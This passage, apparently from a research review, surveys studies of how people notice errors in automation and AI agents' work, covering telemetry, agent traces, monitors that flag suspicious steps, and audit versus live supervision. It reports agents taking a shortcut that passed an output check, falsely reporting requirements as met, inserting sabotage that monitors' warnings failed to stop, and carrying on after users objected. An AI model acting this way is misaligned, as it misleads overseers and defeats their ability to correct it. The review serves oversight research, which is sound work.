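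| Rejection of wrong advice | People detect errors when they have to make a decision | Some, but the task itself prompts them to check |
| Number of requests | People look at the explanation | Some, if they ask more often when something is wrong |
| Detection of a fault that nobody told them to look for | People notice the unexpected | Direct |

In 1995, Richard Ye and Paul Johnson tested how explanations affected auditors' acceptance of an expert system's advice. Justifications, which give the reasons behind a step, changed the auditors' attitudes more than traces of the rules did. This supports Swartout's work on justifications. However, an explanation that makes people accept good advice may also make them accept bad advice.

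Na Du and colleagues (2019) studied the timing of an automated car's explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator. The car gave no explanation, explained before acting, explained afterwards, or explained and let the driver approve the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but with no difference in anxiety or mental workload. None of these measures shows whether the drivers would have noticed a mistake.

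Joseph Mercado and colleagues came closer to that in an experiment published in 2016. People directed unmanned vehicles with help from a program that recommended two plans for each mission, and its top recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions. When the display showed more of the program's reasoning and uncertainty, people made better choices without taking longer. They didn't have to request the extra information, so this is good evidence for showing it when people have a specific recommendation to judge. It is weaker evidence about noticing, because every mission required people to choose between the plans.

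*To Trust or to Think*, by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), is the best-known test of help on request. Its 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait. Taken together, these last three designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing the help immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most.

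The result supports giving explanations on request, and is a reason not to judge designs by user satisfaction. However, participants in this experiment had to click to see the suggestion as well as the explanation, so they could think before any advice influenced them. They also knew there was a decision to make. An operator whose automation acts by itself has neither advantage.

In 2024, Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin reported a similar benefit for second opinions. When people always saw another person's opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they followed fewer bad recommendations but also rejected more good ones. Letting them decide whether to ask for the second opinion could in some cases reduce how often they followed bad recommendations without making them reject more good ones. This fits the argument for requests, since people could save the extra opinion for cases they had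 doubts about.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, much as in the comparison of p × b with c. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. Their overreliance varied with the difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and with the money they could earn. Explanations helped when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. This suggests that ignoring an explanation is often a choice that designers can change.

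More recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose answers can sound convincing when they are wrong. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), 308 people used a model's responses to answer factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the response, whether or not it was correct. They relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. A visible contradiction gives readers a reason to doubt the answer. Participants saw the explanations without having to ask for them, and this did not prevent overreliance.

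Sources are also useful only to people who consult them, and in ordinary use few do. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search page included an AI summary, users clicked a link in the summary on 1 per cent of visits. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and a user may rightly see no need to check a shop's opening hours. The figure does not measure how many errors people missed, but it shows that designers cannot assume people will check an answer because links appear beside it.

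Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to anticipate users' mistakes, as a human adviser does. Their program predicted the choice a person was likely to make and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these contrastive explanations improved participants' own later decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and did not reduce accuracy. The contrastive explanations resemble those of the network expert who gave reasons when disagreeing with a proposal. The experiment measured skill at a task people knew they were doing, so it shows that explanations can address a gap in expectations but leaves open whether they would alert somebody to a change.

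A fair test of on-request explanations would add an unannounced fault to one of these experiments and compare how often people ask for an explanation before and after the fault begins. If they open it in 10 per cent of normal cases and 12 per cent of faulty ones, hardly anything is prompting them to look when there is a fault. If they open it in 70 per cent of faulty cases, and soon enough to act, the display around the explanation is prompting them effectively.

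## Logs and traces in software operations and AI agents

Engineers who run large online services cannot watch their software work, so they rely on telemetry, the data that programs send out about themselves as they run. Telemetry commonly includes logs (time-stamped records of events), metrics (measurements such as the number of failed requests per minute), and traces (records of the steps that programs took to handle a request).

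In the 2010s, engineers began to call this field "observability". Twitter was describing the work of its observability team by 2013, and the word later became the name for a class of commercial products. Engineers usually explain the term with the control-theory definition, which is a reasonable analogy. An engineer can't look inside a running database, but may be able to work out from its response times that it is short of memory.

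The meaning of "observability" changed somewhat when software engineers borrowed the term from control theory. A control theorist takes the sensors as given and applies the rank test. Software engineers have no matrices to test for a payment service, and they can add an output by writing another line of code. "Improving observability" can therefore easily mean collecting more data, which by itself improves only data availability.

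### Jigsaw pieces and outlines

Hebert makes this criticism on the blog of Honeycomb, which sells tools for storing and searching telemetry. The post shows two versions of an 1866 painting by Carl Bloch of people eating in a Roman inn. One is a jigsaw puzzle with all the pieces the right way up, which contains everything in the painting. The other is an outline drawing, which leaves out most of the detail but would be more useful during an outage because it lets a newcomer see the people and tables at once.

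Telemetry is often hard to understand without knowing the code, because programmers name events after parts of it. Honeycomb labelled some of its incoming data with an internal function's name that was almost sixty characters long. Hebert proposes calling the event "ingest", adding a label for the data's format, and keeping the function's name as a detail. Someone who knows the product but not the code could then understand the event, with no new measurement needed.

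The names also affected alerts. Honeycomb had defined its reliability target for incoming data three times, so one fault could page an engineer three times or more. Renaming a piece of code could also silently break a target, which had happened at least once. With a shared name, one target could cover all the entry points.

Merging targets can hide failures at entry points with little traffic, and Hebert accepts that these may still need their own targets. If an entry point that handles 1 per cent of the traffic fails completely, the overall success rate falls only to 99 per cent, so a target of 98 per cent will not set off an alert.

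Honeycomb has a commercial interest in persuading engineers that raw data is not enough, but the example exposes a weakness in its own telemetry. Hebert describes a proposal but does not compare how quickly engineers found faults before and after such a change. The new names would mainly help people who were already investigating. The merged target would do more to help engineers notice problems, since it would replace several confusing pages with one.

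### Incidents that involve automation

Much of the software that engineers supervise is itself automation, and like an autopilot, it can compensate for failures without alerting anyone. A load balancer spreads requests across several servers. Suppose ten servers each run at 60 per cent of capacity. If one fails, the other nine rise to 67 per cent, and if four fail, the remaining six run at 100 per cent. Customers may notice nothing until the fifth failure, and a screen that shows only successful requests will look the same with six servers as with ten.

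In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) studied the role of automation in software incidents. Nash runs the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports. A search for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm" (a flood of automatically repeated requests) found 459 reports, and initial coding narrowed these to 189. The codes recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution, and also covered manual intervention and follow-up work.

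People had to intervene in 75 per cent of the incidents, or about 142 of the 189. A company will probably not publish a report when a load balancer deals with a broken server in a second, so the collection leaves out most of automation's successes, and the figure is not a failure rate for automation in general. It also doesn't measure how often poor feedback delayed the people who intervened. Still, it shows that engineers cannot leave the automation to sort out its own incidents, so they need to be able to find out what it has been doing. Nash, drawing on Dekker and Woods, lists searching for that information among the new tasks that automation creates for people.

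### Rich logs and unforeseen questions

The best reason to keep detailed logs is that an outline like Hebert's has to leave things out, and a later fault may depend on one of them. Charity Majors, a co-founder of Honeycomb, argues on the blog charity.wtf that engineers should record many facts about each event and keep them together rather than in separate stores of metrics, logs and traces.

An event with n fields has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of fields and 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of one or more fields. Four fields give 6 pairs and 15 combinations, while fifty give 1,225 pairs and about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. When a fault affects only one phone model, in one country, after one update, engineers can isolate it only if the record kept those three facts together.

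Majors imagines a credit card company that handles tens of millions of requests a second and tests new payment code on a few users. An engineer selects the requests that the new code handled, compares them with the rest, and finds that some are slow. There may be only a few dozen slow requests a day, far too few to affect the overall averages.

The significance of data depends on context, which is a reason to keep it. An engineer who discards a field may lose something that matters later, as may an analyst who throws out the file on Laurent Kabila. But the engineer in Majors's example already knew which change to suspect. Majors says that without such knowledge, an anomaly has to be fairly large to be detectable, or the search will constantly turn up hundreds of supposed anomalies. Fifty fields form 1,225 pairs, so if each pair has a 1 in 20 chance of looking unusual by accident, about 61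 will look unusual on a day when nothing is wrong.

Engineers can therefore use rich logs to answer questions that nobody foresaw when the software was written, but somebody still has to think of the questions. Jerry Ehman's discovery of the "Wow!" signal looks like a counterexample, because he found it by reading a crude printed log, with room for 360,000 characters a day, and nobody had told him that anything in that stretch of data was special.

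The printout was better suited to the job than it looks. Most positions were blank or held a low digit, so a cluster of letters stood out, and the regular grid let a trained reader see the signal rise and fall. Ehman also read the printouts routinely, so he didn't need a reason to look. The project was searching for signals from other civilisations, so he had a good idea of what would be interesting, though he did not expect to find it that day.

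A log can thus pass the noticing test if its ordinary entries look alike and an expert reads all of it, but the expert may still read it too late to act. The signal lasted 72 seconds, and Ehman found it a few days later. By then it was too late to observe the signal with another telescope, and later searches of the same part of the sky did not find it again. The delay did not stop Ehman from making the discovery, but a log read days later would be useless to an operator who had to act within those 72 seconds.

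### An agent's work in a biology laboratory

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a user, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its trace lacks the printout's regularity. Each step may be a different sentence, command or file, so an important one does not stand out.

Traces can also be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour at 238 words a minute, the average adult reading speed cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). *ParallelPilot* also cites measurements in which coding agents wrote about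 six to nine times as fast as people read. A person who tries to read everything will fall behind, as the alarm printer did at Three Mile Island.

Traces are also hard to use because their order can separate findings that readers need to compare. *Atlas* (2026) reports that researchers built their own tables and graphs to compare findings from distant parts of an agent's log. This is the keyhole effect, and it gets worse when the agent has abandoned an approach, because the final result may give readers no sign that they should look for it in the log.

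Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. The team runs them under fixed conditions and examines the outputs, traces and logs afterward, rather than watching the agents work.

In one task, an agent had to analyse how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method was to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin of error, so they would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed the procedure, it found that the agent had used one fly to represent all the others, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

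In an invented example, three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, so their average speed is 10. An agent that measures only the second fly gets the right answer, but if it measures only the first fly next time, it will get 4. The record of the agent's steps let the team find a fault that the result had hidden. They checked the record because reviewing procedures was part of their job, not because the result gave them a reason to look.

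In the other case, which concerns monitoring, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, who goes by the pseudonym Ryo, showed Passi and Singh a plot with one line for the left front leg and one for the right. A fly's left and right legs alternate as it walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

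Ryo could see this without reading any of the agent's code or reasoning. The plot shows a pattern, as Woods and Sarter demanded, and it could reveal errors he had not thought of, because many different mistakes would disrupt the alternation. He could also see the labelling rule. The agent had to convert the leg's position into speed, smooth the result, and label the leg as on the ground when the smoothed speed was below 20 and as moving when it was above 20.

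Some errors left the plot looking normal. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent had to match the speeds with a second file that recorded when the fly walked. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. If a full step took 50 frames and included one change to swinging and one back, the shift would mislabel 2 of the 50 frames. The lines would still alternate, and the code would run without an error message.

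Passi and Singh discuss this case under "real-time monitoring", but the laboratory had no built-in monitor, and Ryo was not supervising an agent live. His plot is evidence that an expert can design a good cue for a particular task. No one has tested whether people would notice such a cue during a long run while they had other work to do.

### What people find when they check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in a web-browsing agent's work, in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary interface, which displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had failed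 to find the youth price and had estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer.

Another participant ordered a pizza and some side dishes. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the basket, but the basket contained two. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in much the same way.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can be misleading.

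The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. With this interface, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary interface. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The new interface showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had reported meeting, even if the report was false. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to this confidence.

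The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but it shows that an interface can make a trace easier and quicker to use while leaving people just as likely to accept a mistake.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on short programming tasks. An agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, run it and question the agent before accepting the code. Some of the code contained a silent defect that the compulsory tests did not catch. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

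Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. The table shows how far they got on the main route to a fix.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code. All the code was on the screen, so nobody failed for lack of data. Most people made some effort to check, but they often ran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what for. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong.

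People readily noticed visible failures, such as a failed test with a comment explaining it, and may have been more careful for a short while afterward. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when correct work came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it will matter more as agents improve, because more correct work will follow each visible failure.

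Participants fixed 28 per cent of defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Their checks were better targeted in the second round but no more frequent. The defects varied greatly in difficulty, with 8 per cent fixed in one task and 75 per cent in another, so the overall rate is weak evidence about programming in general.

Both experiments asked people to judge finished work, so they test interpretation better than noticing. The same is true of *AgentGUI* (2026), in which eight people used two interfaces to answer prepared questions about agents' runs and therefore knew what to look for. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, which is a good way to separate observability from data availability.

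A trace may also omit what caused an action. The reasoning text that an agent displays can be incomplete or wrong, and Passi and Singh consider it unstable evidence. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time, while sounding very confident.

### Progress summaries and alerts

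Many developers now run several coding agents at once, which makes each one even harder to follow. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 such developers, who sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer. The researchers built a dashboard that summarises each agent's progress and shows which need attention, along with tools for planning and keeping records.

In an experiment with 16 developers, the tools raised the number of tasks completed in a given time by 63 per cent. Participants also reported less effort in keeping track of the agents, but no significant improvement in their sense of control or in how successfully they redirected the agents. A dashboard can show that an agent is waiting for input because the software can detect that state. But an agent that has misunderstood the task and is making steady progress will look like one that is doing well.

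Alerts can help people find problems they would otherwise miss. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested this with 114 people in a time-critical task in which 7,763 critical problems arose. People detected problems better with an AI assistant that planned which brief alerts to give than with a simpler one. They were better at telling real problems from spurious ones. They also caught problems sooner, but only if they had started with little awareness of the situation.

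The AI in that experiment was helping people monitor something other than itself. The experiment is good evidence that well-chosen prompts work, but much weaker evidence that an agent can alert people to its own mistakes, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may find nothing to report. A separate monitor avoids some of this difficulty, but people can ignore it. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not thought much about the alerts.

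### Finding 2 steps in 400

Suppose that an agent takes 400 steps and 2 of them depart from the plan. A supervisor has time to read 20 steps and picks them at random. The chance of finding at least one of the departures is

1 − (380/400 × 379/399) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 per cent. Now suppose that a program flags suspicious steps and catches each departure independently with a probability of 0.7. The chance that it catches at least one is

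1 − 0.3² = 0.91

or 91 per cent. To do as well by reading at random, the supervisor would have to read about 280 of the 400 steps.

The flagging program will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 398 ordinary steps, the supervisor will have to read about 20 of them as well as the real departures. That is about as much reading as before, with a much better chance of success. The supervisor must also recognise a departure on seeing it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence of it. At that rate, the chance of success falls from 91 to about 84 per cent.

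A 400-step run is long by the standard of published tests. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 runs on three benchmarks, where the average length ranged from 10 to 33 steps and the longest run reached 200. A supervisor could read all of one short run, but twelve agents that take 33 steps each produce nearly 400 steps in total.

The calculation assumes that the program catches or misses each departure independently. If both departures come from the same misunderstanding, the program may catch both or neither, and the chance of finding at least one could be as low as 70 per cent.

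A more serious difficulty is defining what counts as a departure. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of methods, distinguishes between programs that learn this from earlier runs and programs that follow specified rules. A program that learns from earlier runs might classify the single fly as normal if agents had often taken that shortcut before, and it might flag a sensible new method. A rule that every fly must have its own average would catch the shortcut, but only if someone had thought to write that rule.

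For a departure that the program cannot recognise, the 0.7 falls to zero, while a supervisor reading at random still has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. It therefore makes sense to read a few unflagged steps as well. This will rarely catch a particular error, but over many runs it can reveal kinds of error that the program has no rule for yet.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers wrote descriptions of various kinds of misbehaviour and had language models flag matching behaviour in agents' logs. This helped them find shortcuts and serious failures that did not show up in test scores. For example, an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card number may both score zero, though the leak is much worse. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand to see whether the flags were right, but this could not show how much misbehaviour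 the descriptions missed.

### Audit, debugging and live supervision

The same log can serve several purposes, and a log that is good enough for one may be nearly useless for another.

| Use | Question | When people need the answer | What they need from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Did the agent follow an acceptable method? | Before anyone relies on the result | A complete account that the agent cannot alter |
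| Debugging | Why did this failure happen? | In time to repair it or prevent another | Detailed events that engineers can search and combine |
| Live supervision | Is something going wrong that nobody suspects? | Before the agent does something hard to undo | A few clear signs of departure from what should be happening |

Access on request, as with flight recorders, works well for auditors, whose job is to look, and for people debugging, who already have a failure to investigate. A live supervisor may have neither reason to look, so, as noted earlier, something has to prompt the supervisor in time. A complete log helps auditors but burdens live supervisors, so a company that offers one has not yet met the supervisors' needs.

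It is unclear how much developers supervise coding agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in mid-2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents as they worked. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning during a run, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They often gave agents small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards, so this was not necessarily careless. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), by contrast, 57 per cent of the developers surveyed said they watched agents' output and intervened when necessary. The findings may differ because some survey respondents counted occasional glances as watching, or because the two groups worked differently. Neither finding shows how many problems the developers noticed.

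*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 incidents in which people's interactions with agents failed. Some errors spread before anyone noticed them. For example, an agent from Lovable, a service that builds applications for its users, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. The publishing process didn't catch the mistake, and more than 170 applications were published with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. A collection of incidents includes only errors that somebody discovered, so it will tend to undercount errors that go unnoticed.

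The collection also has 60 incidents in which nobody intervened in time and 42 in which an intervention or a handover failed. In 25 of those 42, the user objected but the agent carried on. These users had noticed the problem but lacked directability. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had given up on correcting agents mid-task, and would instead stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.
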